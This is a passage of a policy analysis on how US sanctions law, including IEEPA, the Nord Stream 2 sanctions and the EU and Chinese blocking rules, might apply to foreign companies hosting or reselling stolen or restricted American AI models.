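IEEPA, the emergency powers act behind the cyber order, bars the President from restricting, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to apply "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute lists publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds as examples.

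In 2020, two federal judges relied on the exemption to block a ban on TikTok. Acting on an IEEPA order from President Trump, the Commerce Department had moved to prohibit app stores from offering the Chinese-owned video app and US companies from hosting it. The government argued that it was regulating business services, but the judges found that it was probably also restricting the flow of videos and other informational materials. Congress later passed a separate law against the app, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. The exemption did not apply to that law because it did not rest on IEEPA.

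A host of a stolen model could argue that the exemption for informational materials covers weights, because they are information in digital form and Congress deliberately did not restrict the format. The government would reply that everything on the statutory list is something a person reads, watches or looks at, while weights are a working component of a machine. OFAC's Iran regulations also deny the exemption to software subject to the EAR. No appeals court has decided whether weights qualify.

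The removal of ECCN 4E091 somewhat weakens the government's position. Congress excluded from the exemption certain exports that US law already controls for national security, nonproliferation or antiterrorism reasons. While weights had an entry on the control list, government lawyers could have argued that the exclusion applied to them. That argument would be harder to make now that BIS treats weights as EAR99.

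A model's answers look more like the items on the list, since they are text that people read. But OFAC has long held that the exemption covers only material "fully created and in existence" when the transaction occurs. In 2011 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted that reading when it upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had sold software and related services to Iranian companies. An answer does not exist until a customer asks for it, so under this rule the exemption more plausibly covers a stored weights file than the text it produces. The court deferred to OFAC's interpretation, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in that way, so a new case could come out differently.

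The exemption would do little for a host whose customers are all in Indonesia, because no information enters or leaves the United States. It would matter more for Americans who used the service or downloaded published weights. Even then, OFAC could freeze the host's bank balance and forbid Americans to sell it servers. The State Department sanctioned the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya in September 2024, although the exemption protects news.

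### Tornado Cash and property nobody owns

IEEPA lets the President block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Courts had to decide what counts as property after OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. The Treasury said that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion.

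Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them. The case concerned Tornado Cash's "immutable" programs, which nobody can alter, delete or switch off. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to control the code. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that nobody could own these programs because nobody could exclude others from using them. They also rejected the government's description of the programs as contracts or services, and wrote that it was up to Congress to fill any gap in the law. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

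The ruling offers a commercial host little protection. The host is a company with bank accounts, equipment and staff, and it can delete its copy of the model or change the password. It also provides a service in the ordinary sense, because people run its servers and it charges for access. The judges left intact OFAC's power over programs that someone can still control.

The argument becomes stronger if the thief publishes the weights and thousands of people download them. No one could then withdraw the model from circulation, much as no one can withdraw Tornado Cash. OFAC could answer that each copy is a file on somebody's disk, and that its owner can keep others out. It would then have to act against individual operators, because listing the model by name might not survive in court. The New Orleans decision binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so courts elsewhere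 could rule differently.

### Resellers of American models

Some foreign companies sell access to American models without holding any weights. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, which their developers do not offer in China. The resellers advertise on GitHub, Telegram and the Chinese shopping site Taobao, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad. Feldman argues that Washington already has the tools to act against them.

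The grounds for listing a reseller are less obvious than those for listing Aeza. Breaking a developer's terms of service is not the same as hacking, and a customer who buys an answer has not received a trade secret. OFAC would have a stronger case if a reseller used stolen passwords or payment cards, or collected answers in bulk for a company distilling the model.

Sanctioning the Beijing sellers might not change much, since their income is in yuan and the developers already ban them. The suppliers of the foreign accounts look more exposed to sanctions. If a company in Singapore registered accounts in bulk for resellers, OFAC could put pressure on its bank and threaten its access to American services, and US developers would have a name to screen for. The developers can also close the accounts themselves because every request passes through their servers, a remedy they lack against the host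 of a stolen model.

As of early December 2026, OFAC had not publicly listed any hosting or cloud company for running a stolen AI model. US officials have threatened Chinese AI developers over Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, but a developer that releases a model is easier to accuse than a company that rents out the servers. The closest cases still involve hosts that served ransomware groups. In those cases, the FBI and its partners could cite victims, malware samples and seized machines as evidence. If a stolen model runs behind a login page, outside investigators might be able to examine only its answers.

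## The Nord Stream 2 sanctions on pipe-laying contractors

Few governments would defend a company that rents servers to ransomware gangs, so OFAC could list bulletproof hosts with little diplomatic friction. In December 2019 Congress threatened similar penalties against Allseas, a Swiss-based engineering company with a lawful contract to lay the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. But the German government wanted the pipeline finished. Allseas stopped work at once, and Russian ships completed the pipeline 21 months later.

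Nord Stream 2 consists of two pipes on the bed of the Baltic Sea, beside an earlier pair that opened in 2011. It would have doubled the route's capacity to 110 billion cubic meters of gas a year. Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, owned it through a Swiss company, Nord Stream 2 AG. Gardner (2019), in *Russia gas export pipeline in jeopardy as Trump signs sanctions bill*, puts the cost at $11 billion, half of it from five European energy companies.

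### A law aimed at a few ships

By December 2019 contractors had laid about 2,200 of the pipeline's 2,360 kilometers, according to DW's *Can Nord Stream 2 pipeline still be completed?* (2020). Most of the money was already spent, so threatening the financiers would have achieved little. But Gazprom still needed pipe-laying ships to finish the pipeline. Crews on these ships weld sections of pipe together and lower the pipe to the seabed as the ship moves slowly forward. The ship must control its position precisely, because a sudden drift can buckle the pipe. Only a handful of companies own ships that can do this over long distances at sea.

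Congress had already passed a broader law in 2017. Section 232 of the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act lets the President sanction anyone who knowingly provides $1 million or more in goods or services for building Russian export pipelines. The sanctions are optional, and he must coordinate them with allies. President Trump did not use Section 232 against Nord Stream 2 until his last full day in office.

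Congress left the President less choice in the *Protecting Europe's Energy Security Act of 2019* (PEESA), which he signed on December 20 as part of the annual defense bill. The State Department had 60 days to name ships that had laid pipe at depths of 100 feet or more for Nord Stream 2, or for TurkStream in the Black Sea, and the foreign people and companies that had knowingly sold, leased or provided those ships. The President then had to freeze their US property and bar their officers and controlling shareholders from the country, unless he issued a waiver. The law would expire after five years.

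The Maritime Executive's *Nord Stream 2 to Move Ahead Without Allseas* notes that these terms applied almost exclusively to Allseas, which had worked on both pipelines.

### Why Allseas stopped at once

Two days before Trump signed the bill, Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Johnson wrote to Edward Heerema, the chief executive of Allseas. They warned that his company could lose its Houston subsidiary, its money in US banks, and any of its ships that entered US waters. They named three of the ships. They wrote that if Allseas worked for "even a single day" after the signing, it would risk "potentially fatal" sanctions.

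PEESA appeared to give contractors longer than that. The President could not sanction a company if he certified that it had made good-faith efforts to wind down within 30 days. The senators argued that a contractor that spent those 30 days rushing to finish the pipeline could not qualify for this exception. In *Brief Senator Cruz an Allseas*, Ebert (2019), a communications manager for Nord Stream 2, forwarded the letter to the premier of the German state where the pipeline comes ashore. He complained of colonial threats and wrote that Cruz was deliberately ignoring the wind-down period in his own law.

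OFAC agreed with the senators. In guidance issued on the day of the signing, which MassPoint quotes, it told companies that their ships must "immediately cease construction-related activity". Most of the recent wind-down provisions had given companies until the end of the period to stop, according to Reed Smith's *US wades into Baltic and Black Sea pipeline politics* (2020). The law firm thought the stricter reading probably reflected how close the pipeline was to completion.

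Reuters saw Allseas's statement announcing the suspension shortly before Trump signed the bill, and no US agency ever had to sanction the company. Allseas had only the last 7 percent of the route left to lay, and earning that money would have put its American business and banking at risk.

### The port and the insurers

Russia began preparing a ship of its own, the Akademik Cherskiy. In June 2020 five senators introduced a second bill because two Russian-owned vessels could probably lay the remaining 160 kilometers, as Zengerle and Gardner reported for Reuters. The owners of those vessels had few dealings with the United States, so the senators targeted the European companies that supported the ships.

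In August Cruz, Johnson and Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Fährhafen Sassnitz, the company that runs Mukran port on the German island of Rügen. Ships working on the pipeline used the port as a staging post. AP's *U.S. Senators Take Aim at German Port Over Russia Pipeline* reports that it lay in Chancellor Angela Merkel's constituency. The town of Sassnitz and the state of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania owned the port, DW reports, so the senators were threatening a publicly owned German port with the loss of its commercial and financial ties to the United States. In a Bundestag (2020) paper, German lawmakers compared the tactic to a mafia protection racket against an ally.

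The port went on serving the Russian ships. It had much less to lose in the United States than Allseas did, and its owners were politicians who supported the pipeline.

Congress passed the second bill on January 1, 2021, over a Trump veto unrelated to pipelines. The law expanded the definition of pipe-laying to include supporting work such as surveying, trenching and placing rocks. It also covered companies that insured the ships, upgraded them or installed welding equipment. Steptoe's *US Tightens Sanctions on Nord Stream 2, TurkStream Pipeline Projects* explains that, for Nord Stream 2 alone, the law extended to testing, inspection and certification.

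In February the State Department told Congress that 18 companies had wound down their work and would not face sanctions. Offshore Engineer's *Baker Hughes, 17 Other Firms Quit Nord Stream 2 Pipeline Project* lists 15 insurers, the American oilfield company Baker Hughes, the German engineering group Bilfinger and DNV GL, a Norwegian company that verifies pipelines. A spokesman for a German business association said US officials had contacted several companies directly, according to Pipeline Technology Journal's *18 European Companies Bail on Nord Stream 2*.

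The withdrawals are weaker evidence that the law was working than their number implies, though State Department spokesman Ned Price called them proof. Bilfinger told reporters that its work was already complete, although it had cited the sanctions in January. Pipe-laying continued without the 15 insurers, so the ships' owners must have found other cover or gone without it.

As a concession to allies, the amended law required the State Department to consult European governments before imposing sanctions. It also exempted those governments and any of their entities "not operating as a business enterprise", according to the U.S. Code, which offered a way around the sanctions. Within days, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania set up a public foundation for climate protection, funded mostly by Nord Stream 2 AG. The foundation could buy equipment and services for the pipeline from companies that feared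 dealing with Nord Stream 2 AG directly.

### The German objections

Merkel's government argued that Germany and the European Union should decide where Europe's gas came from. DW's *Germany, EU decry US Nord Stream sanctions* (2019) reports that after Trump signed the first law, a government spokeswoman called it meddling in German internal affairs. Germany was giving up coal and nuclear power and said it needed the gas. The EU had already adopted a regulation in 2019 that made it harder for Gazprom to both own and operate the pipeline, according to the Baker Institute.

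The legal objection was that Allseas had broken no European law and its work in the Baltic had no necessary connection to the United States. An EU spokesman condemned sanctions on companies "conducting legitimate business". US officials could answer that every country may choose whom it admits and whom its banks serve. But a contractor with a Houston office and dollar accounts had little real choice about complying. Washington had met the same complaint in 1982, when it tried to stop an earlier Soviet gas pipeline. This time, however, the EU did not extend its blocking statute to cover the US laws.

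Germans also suspected a commercial motive, because the United States was trying to sell Europe its liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship. In August 2020, Finance Minister Olaf Scholz offered US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin up to €1 billion in public money for LNG terminals on the German coast in return for the "unhindered construction and operation" of Nord Stream 2, as quoted in DW's *Germany offered US 'dirty deal' over Nord Stream 2 sanctions*. He also proposed compensation for Ukraine and Poland.

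Washington did not accept the offer. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2021), which opposed both the pipeline and the terminals, published the letter the following February and argued that the offer disproved the German government's claim that Nord Stream 2 was purely a private business project. That criticism is fair. The offer also weakens the objection to US interference, because Scholz had been willing to negotiate over German energy policy with the government he accused of meddling in it.

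### The US and Polish case

The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all opposed the pipeline. Russia had cut gas deliveries during price disputes, and a direct route to Germany would let it put pressure on Ukraine or Poland without interrupting supplies to its best customers. About 80 percent of Russia's gas exports to Europe crossed Ukraine before the first Nord Stream opened, but about 45 percent did in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nord Stream 2 Natural Gas Pipeline to Germany Halted* (2022). Ukraine earned billions of dollars from this transit.

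Nord Stream 2 would also bypass Poland, whose governments had opposed the project from the start. They saw it as a way to divide Europe, because Germany would gain secure supplies while its eastern neighbors became easier to threaten. They did not accept that the pipeline was a purely German matter, since other countries would bear the risks.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and its gas cuts to much of Europe that year support the warnings about dependence. But a government could accept every US argument about Russia and still raise the legal objection to sanctions against its own companies.

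### Russian ships and the waiver

Work resumed in December 2020, a year after Allseas left, when the Russian vessel Fortuna began laying pipe in German waters. Trump sanctioned the ship and its owner, KVT-RUS, the next month. President Biden's State Department listed both again in February but named no German companies, as S&P Global's *US lawmakers hit out at Biden administration over 'inadequate' Nord Stream 2* (2021) reports, and the pipe-laying continued.

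That left the administration with a difficult choice, which Brookings' *Nord Stream 2* described before the pipeline was finished. Sanctions on Russian entities had failed, and the next step would have been to sanction German and other European companies, just as Biden was trying to repair relations with Berlin.

On May 19, 2021, Secretary of State Blinken (2021), in *Nord Stream 2 and European Energy Security*, announced a sanctions list of four vessels, five entities and one individual, but immediately waived the sanctions on Nord Stream 2 AG and its chief executive, Matthias Warnig. Morrison Foerster's *Senate Republicans Introduce Legislation to Impose Sanctions on Nord Stream 2* (2021) reports that the waiver drew praise in Germany and criticism from Eastern Europe and both US parties. Risch and McCaul (2021), two senior Republicans, objected in a letter to Blinken that it would give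 Russia more leverage over allies' energy.

In a joint statement that July, Germany promised to act against Russia, possibly with sanctions, if Russia used energy as a weapon or committed further aggression against Ukraine. It also agreed to invest in Ukrainian energy and to press for an extension of Ukraine's gas transit contract. The Polish and Ukrainian foreign ministers criticized the deal the same day.

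Gazprom announced in September 2021 that it had finished the pipeline. That month the House voted for mandatory sanctions with no national interest waiver. By late November, when the Senate was debating its own version of the bill, the German government had defended Nord Stream 2 in a paper for Congress, according to OSW (2021), a Polish research center. The House measure did not become law.

The pipeline still needed German certification. On February 22, 2022, Scholz, by then chancellor, withdrew an official finding that certification depended on. Biden ended the waiver the next day and sanctioned Nord Stream 2 AG, Warnig and other officers. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, and the pipeline never entered service.

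PEESA expired in December 2024. Days earlier, the State Department moved people and companies it had sanctioned under the act to Executive Order 14024, the main Russia sanctions order, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US targets individuals and companies involved in constructing Russia's Nord Stream 2* (2024). Foreign banks that deal with Nord Stream 2 AG therefore still risk losing their US accounts.

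### Delay, cost and diplomatic price

Allseas would probably have finished in early 2020, so the sanctions delayed completion by roughly a year and a half. Denmark also delayed the project by withholding its permit until October 2019, and objections from environmental groups stopped work in German waters for a time in early 2021.

Nobody outside the project has reliable figures for what the delay cost. As a rough guide, if capital cost the owners 5 percent a year, leaving $11 billion idle for 18 months would cost about $800 million. That is a substantial loss, and the United States spent almost nothing to impose it, but a state company can absorb it for a project its government wants.

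The diplomatic damage was greater. The United States quarreled with Germany and the EU for more than two years, and Biden gave up his strongest remaining sanctions to end the dispute. The damage did not last. Scholz, who had called the 2019 law a severe intervention in German affairs, stopped the pipeline when Russia prepared to invade Ukraine.

The delay may have made that decision easier. If the pipeline had opened in 2020, German customers might have depended on it by 2022, and Scholz would have had to cut off gas they were using. Ukraine may also have gained. Gazprom signed a new five-year transit contract with Ukraine in December 2019, days after Allseas stopped work. Negotiations had begun earlier, but Gazprom now needed Ukraine's pipes for longer than it had planned. These benefits are plausible but uncertain, because nobody can know what Germany and Russia would have done with a working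 pipeline.

The suppliers' responses are easier to explain.

| Supplier | What it could lose in the United States | Response | Effect on the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allseas | Houston subsidiary, dollar accounts, use of its ships in US waters | Stopped at once | Pipe-laying halted for a year |
| European insurers and DNV GL | Valuable US business | Withdrew by February 2021 | Pipe-laying continued |
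| Sassnitz port | Little | Kept serving the ships | None |
| Owners of the Russian ships | Almost nothing | Finished the work | Pipeline completed |

Allseas was vulnerable to the sanctions because it depended on American business, and its departure mattered because few others could do its work. The insurers depended on American business too, but the Russian side could manage without them. Gazprom also had the backing of a state that could find ships and accept a loss.

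The original contractors had laid about 130 kilometers a month since the summer of 2018, while the Russian ships that replaced them took nine months to lay the last 160. At that pace, the whole pipeline would have taken them more than ten years. Sanctions on a scarce supplier can therefore do far more early in a project than near its end. How much they could do against a data center depends largely on how hard its owner would be to replace.

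## How allies and other states resist extraterritorial measures

Germany protested against the Nord Stream 2 sanctions but never forbade its companies to obey them. In 1982, during a dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments ordered their companies to ignore US export rules, and President Reagan withdrew the rules within five months.

### The Siberian pipeline dispute

After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and barred US companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to US companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under US licenses. The June rules also covered foreign products derived from US technical data, much as the foreign direct product rule does today. Several European companies had signed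 their contracts before the ban.

On August 2, 1982, Lord Cockfield, the British trade secretary, used a 1980 law protecting trading interests to forbid four companies to comply with the US restrictions. According to Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament, an opposition peer said about 3,000 jobs were at stake. Another said that unemployment was close to 20 percent in Clydebank, where John Brown Engineering worked. Speakers also resented that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. Britain eventually issued such orders to seven companies (Hansard, 1986).

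France went further and ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship 21 compressors it had agreed to build. The company claimed that its employees risked civil and criminal penalties if they refused (Appleton 1984, *Dresser Industries*). On August 26 the freighter Borodine left Le Havre with the first three. Two hours later, the Commerce Department requested an order denying Dresser France all US exports, which it obtained that day. By then Britain, West Germany and Italy had told their companies to proceed, according to the newspaper report *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S.* (Papers Past). Commerce issued similar orders that autumn against companies in Italy, Scotland and West Germany.

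Dresser asked a US court to block the order. The judge refused without deciding whether Commerce had jurisdiction, and Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13 before any court ruled on that question. In return, the allies agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods and to monitor financial dealings with the Soviet Union. When a reporter asked Reagan whether he had "caved in", he denied it (Reagan Library, 1982). The allies gave up little, because the existing pipeline contracts went ahead. Appleton judged the sanctions "an overwhelming failure".

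European governments were in an unusually strong position. A few large engineering companies were doing the work, each government could order its own companies to deliver, and Washington would have had to keep punishing its closest allies' industries. A government is less likely to make that effort for a small hosting company.

### The objection from international law and the US reply

The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the European Union, set out its legal objection on August 12. International law generally lets a state regulate conduct on its own territory and the conduct of its own nationals abroad. The Community argued that the June rules had neither basis because they applied to European companies working in Europe. It relied on the International Court of Justice's 1970 Barcelona Traction judgment, which emphasized a company's place of incorporation and registered office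 when deciding its nationality, so by the Community's reasoning a French company with a Texan parent was French.

The Community also rejected the idea that a product stays American after it leaves the United States. "Goods and technology do not have any nationality," it wrote. It pointed out that US law discouraged American companies from joining foreign boycotts, so Washington was demanding conduct from European companies that it did not accept from its own.

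The US government argued in the Dresser case that nationality should depend on who controls a company, and a Dallas company controlled Dresser France. It also argued that licensing technology does not transfer ownership, so US jurisdiction lasts as long as the license. If Congress had authorized the controls, US courts had to apply them even where they conflicted with international law. Appleton concluded that neither side's principles settled how far US jurisdiction extended.

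The objection rarely helps a company in an American court because of the last US argument, but it matters more in diplomacy and in other countries' courts. In September 1982, for example, a Dutch court held that the United States could not justify applying the embargo to an American company's Dutch subsidiary on the grounds of protecting its own security.

The Community dismissed two more disputed grounds for jurisdiction. A state may claim power over foreign acts that threaten its security, if legal systems generally treat them as crimes. The Community dismissed this ground because Reagan had used his foreign policy powers, not his national security powers. A state may also claim power over foreign acts that cause direct and substantial harm on its territory. The Community dismissed this ground because selling compressors to the Soviet Union did no direct harm inside the United States.

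Washington would have a better answer in the case of a stolen AI model, because hacking and theft are crimes in most countries and the developer suffers the loss in the United States. BIS also justifies its chip controls on national security grounds. But these arguments justify action against the thief better than action against a host that took no part in the break-in. If US officials claimed authority over a Malaysian host only because its chips or its copy of the file had an American origin, Malaysia could raise nearly the same objection as the Community did.

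### The EU blocking statute

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute as a general defense in 1996, after the US Congress passed laws that threatened foreign companies over trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya. *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute*, a commentary on the leading case, explains that the EU meant to nullify the effects of those laws. Article 5 prohibits EU companies and residents from complying with the foreign laws listed in the statute's annex (Elvinger Hoss, *Foreign sanctions*, 2022). Other articles stop EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws and let companies sue to recover losses caused by their application. A company may ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously damage its interests.

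The annex to the EU blocking statute covers US laws on Cuba and Iran, and the EU updated it in August 2018 when the United States restored its Iran sanctions. It does not list the EAR or the cyber sanctions order that OFAC has used against hosting companies. So a German host that shut down a stolen model because of a threat under either one would not breach the statute.

The leading case on the EU blocking statute began in November 2018, when OFAC put Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank with a branch in Hamburg, on the SDN List. Within days, Telekom Deutschland, part of Deutsche Telekom, terminated the branch's phone and internet contracts. The branch could not do business without them, so it sued. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to continue the service until the normal notice periods ended, and an appeals court later sent questions about Article 5 of the statute to the EU's Court of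 Justice.

In December 2021 the Court of Justice held that Article 5 applies even if no US agency has ordered the company to do anything. A company can still end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it acted to comply with a listed US law, it must prove that it had another reason. The Court also told national judges to consider whether reviving the contract would have disproportionate economic effects on the company. Mondaq's *Locked in by the EU Blocking Ordinance* therefore goes too far in reading the judgment as invalidating any termination motivated by US sanctions. Steptoe's *First Court of Justice judgment to interpret EU Blocking Statute* similarly finds the ruling more nuanced than the advocate general's advice to the Court.

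Most companies with US business obeyed Washington anyway. Deutsche Telekom earned about half of its revenue in the United States, while Germany's maximum fine for breaching the statute was €500,000. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project in 2018 after it failed to get a US waiver. A company that declines new Iranian customers is also hard to catch, because it can give any commercial reason. The Bank Melli ruling helps a customer whose contract a supplier cancels but does little for one that is refused a contract from the start.

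Permission to comply with US sanctions is hard to get. According to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20, Bank Melli Iran*, the Hamburg appeals court understood that the Commission grants it sparingly and that a risk of financial loss is not enough. Noerr's *EU Blocking Regulation vs US secondary sanctions* describes companies as "increasingly between a rock and a hard place".

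The difference from 1982 is partly in method. Britain and France gave orders to named companies about particular contracts and were prepared to quarrel with Washington over each one, whereas the blocking statute leaves each company to disobey the United States alone. In *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*, Nephew (2019) attributes Europe's greater compliance in the preceding years to political, economic and social changes, but he considers that cooperation brittle and does not expect US economic predominance to last indefinitely.

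### INSTEX

France, Germany and the United Kingdom also tried to give companies a way to trade with Iran without using dollars. In January 2019 they founded INSTEX, a company that would match payments so that no money had to cross the Iranian border. If a German company sold medicine to Iran and a French company bought pistachios there, the French buyer could pay the German seller through INSTEX. A partner body in Iran would arrange for the medicine importer to pay the pistachio exporter in rials.

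INSTEX completed one transaction, an export of medical goods in early 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten governments, voted to dissolve it on March 9, 2023. In *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (UK government, 2023), the three founders blamed Iran, saying it had blocked every later proposal despite strong demand from European exporters.

The founders had an interest in that explanation, and Iran had its own complaints. It wanted to sell oil, but INSTEX concentrated on humanitarian goods, which US sanctions already allowed in principle. The scheme therefore never showed whether companies would use a European channel for trade that Washington prohibited. Large companies with American business had little reason to try, because they still faced secondary sanctions. A host that can already collect its fees through local banks would gain little from such a channel.

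### Exemptions for allies with their own controls

Japan and the Netherlands have mostly bargained with the United States over chipmaking equipment. Tokyo Electron, ASML and other companies in the two countries make machines that Chinese chip factories would struggle to replace. After talks with Washington in early 2023, Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. The Netherlands began requiring them in September for some of ASML's advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon.

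The United States kept the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) as a threat. Press reports in July 2024 said that US officials had warned the Japanese and Dutch governments they might use it if Tokyo Electron and ASML kept giving China access to advanced technology. When BIS issued its chipmaking equipment rules that December, it exempted machines from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan.

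An exemption from US export rules can let an allied government make the licensing decision instead. BIS had required ASML to get US licenses for two older lithography machines, the 1970i and 1980i. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought both under its own rules, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch could in principle approve a sale that the Americans would have refused. Washington gained a control that Dutch customs officers enforce, which a US rule alone could not provide.

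Allies that made concessions still face US pressure. Early in 2025, according to press reports, the Trump administration asked Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their engineers' maintenance of chipmaking machines already in China. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would set allies a deadline to match US controls on chipmaking equipment and apply the FDPR to their companies if the allies missed it. Allies could reasonably doubt that their earlier concessions were worthwhile.

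Malaysia, which makes no such machines, has less to bargain with. In October 2025, seeking relief from US tariffs, it signed a trade agreement with the United States and promised to align with US export controls and prevent its companies from undermining them. Many of those tariffs rested on IEEPA, so the Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026 weakened the American side of the bargain.

The same approach could work against hosts of stolen models. If Malaysia made it a crime to knowingly run a stolen model, Malaysian police could seize the servers, as Dutch police did with Zservers. The host could not then claim that its government permitted the business. BIS has less to offer in return than it had in 2024, because it no longer has a control on model weights from which it could exempt anyone.

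### China's blocking rules

China's Ministry of Commerce issued blocking rules in January 2021. If a foreign law prevents a Chinese company from trading normally with a third country, the company must report this to the ministry. If officials find the law's reach unjustified, the ministry can forbid companies to obey it. A company can apply for an exemption, and one that loses money because another company obeyed the foreign law can sue in a Chinese court.

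China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, adopted in June 2021, lets the government freeze property, refuse visas and forbid transactions in response to foreign sanctions. Article 12 forbids any organization or individual to carry out or help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organizations. Unlike the EU blocking statute, the law has no list of foreign laws, so the government can apply it to new US measures without amending it.

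China issued its first order under the 2021 blocking rules on May 2, 2026. *China orders non-compliance with US sanctions on 5 firms* (Yilmaz, 2026) reports that the ministry told companies not to recognize or comply with OFAC's listing of five oil refiners accused of buying Iranian oil. One of them, Hengli, is among China's largest private refiners, according to *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. *China issues first prohibition order to safeguard international trade order*, in the Communist Party-owned Global Times, compares the order to the EU's 1996 statute. The comparison is fair, since both measures forbid companies to obey US sanctions on trade with third countries.

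China's bank regulator had given the largest banks different advice a few days earlier. It had asked them to review their dealings with the five refiners and pause new yuan loans, but not to call in existing ones, according to people Bloomberg interviewed. The regulator made the request orally and did not comment on the report. The Business Times notes that the biggest state banks had complied with earlier US sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and even on senior Hong Kong officials.

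The ministry's instruction told refiners, traders and smaller companies that Beijing would support them against Washington, while the regulator's protected banks whose dollar business was too valuable to risk. The loans were in yuan and needed no American bank, so the case is good evidence that secondary sanctions can affect lending inside China, although it rests on unnamed sources. Világgazdaság's *Kína a nyilvánosság előtt ellenáll, a háttérben mégis befekszik az amerikai szankcióknak* (2026), a Hungarian account of the same story, points to the exemption clause in the blocking rules, which a bank could use to obey Washington without breaking Chinese law.

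In September, Congress passed a law on Russia and Iran that authorizes tariffs of up to 100 percent on certain countries that import Russian oil or gas. Xinhua's *China opposes "secondary sanctions," urges U.S. to maintain stable trade ties* (2026) reports that China objected to sanctions without UN authorization and reserved the right to respond. According to Global Times' *China urges US to correct wrongful practices over sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026), China made a similar protest in November after the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over Cuba, reportedly the first such case.

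### China's own extraterritorial controls

In October 2025 China announced extraterritorial export rules for rare earths, similar to those it had long condemned. Foreign companies would need a Chinese license to export certain products from one foreign country to another. China dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electric motors and chipmaking equipment.

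| What the rule covers | United States | China, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign products with domestic content | Controlled US content above 25 percent of value, for most destinations | Chinese rare earth content of 0.1 percent of value |
| Foreign products made with domestic technology | Foreign direct product rule | Products made with Chinese technology for mining or processing rare earths |
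| Affiliates of listed companies | Affiliates Rule | A similar ownership rule |

Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) describes the content threshold in China's rare-earth export rule, and Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) describes its technology test. If a Dutch company had sold a $200,000 machine to a buyer in South Korea, $200 worth of Chinese rare earths in the machine would have been enough to require a license from Beijing. The rule also barred licenses for military users.

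China suspended its rare earth export requirement for foreign companies before it took effect. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that Beijing did this in exchange for the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule. This is the clearest recent case of a foreign government making Washington suspend an extraterritorial measure. China did so by threatening American and allied manufacturers with shortages, and had not yet issued any orders under its blocking rules.

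In November 2026, as BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On November 24 China also extended until January 27 the suspension of its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, points out that general licensing requirements and the prohibition on exports to US military users remain. China can therefore still delay shipments by processing licenses slowly.

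The United States could find it harder to sanction a Chinese-owned host while these talks continue. OFAC might decide that stopping one copy of a stolen model is not worth a shortage of magnets, especially if other copies probably exist.

### A host caught between two laws

Suppose OFAC lists a Chinese company for stealing an American model. The company rents servers from a Malaysian host that also owns an office and a small data center in Shanghai. If the host keeps the customer, OFAC can list the host for supporting it. If the host cancels the contract, the customer can sue in China under Article 12, and a Chinese court could seize the Shanghai assets to pay a judgment.

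The host will probably compare what it could lose in each country. If nearly all of its chips and bank loans depend on the United States, it will give up the Shanghai office. It might also delay the decision, blame a technical fault or let the contract expire, so that neither government has clear evidence of its motive. A host with no business in China does not face this choice, because a Chinese judgment would be hard to enforce in Malaysia.

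In Europe, a host's legal risk in dropping a sanctioned customer depends on the sanctions program. If OFAC listed an Iranian customer under its Iran sanctions, a German host that dropped the customer could face the same claim Telekom did. OFAC could avoid this conflict by listing the customer only under the cyber order.

### Europe's plans to depend less on US cloud companies

European governments worry that a US order could cut off their computing services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market and European providers about 15 percent, according to 2025 estimates by the market research company Synergy Research.

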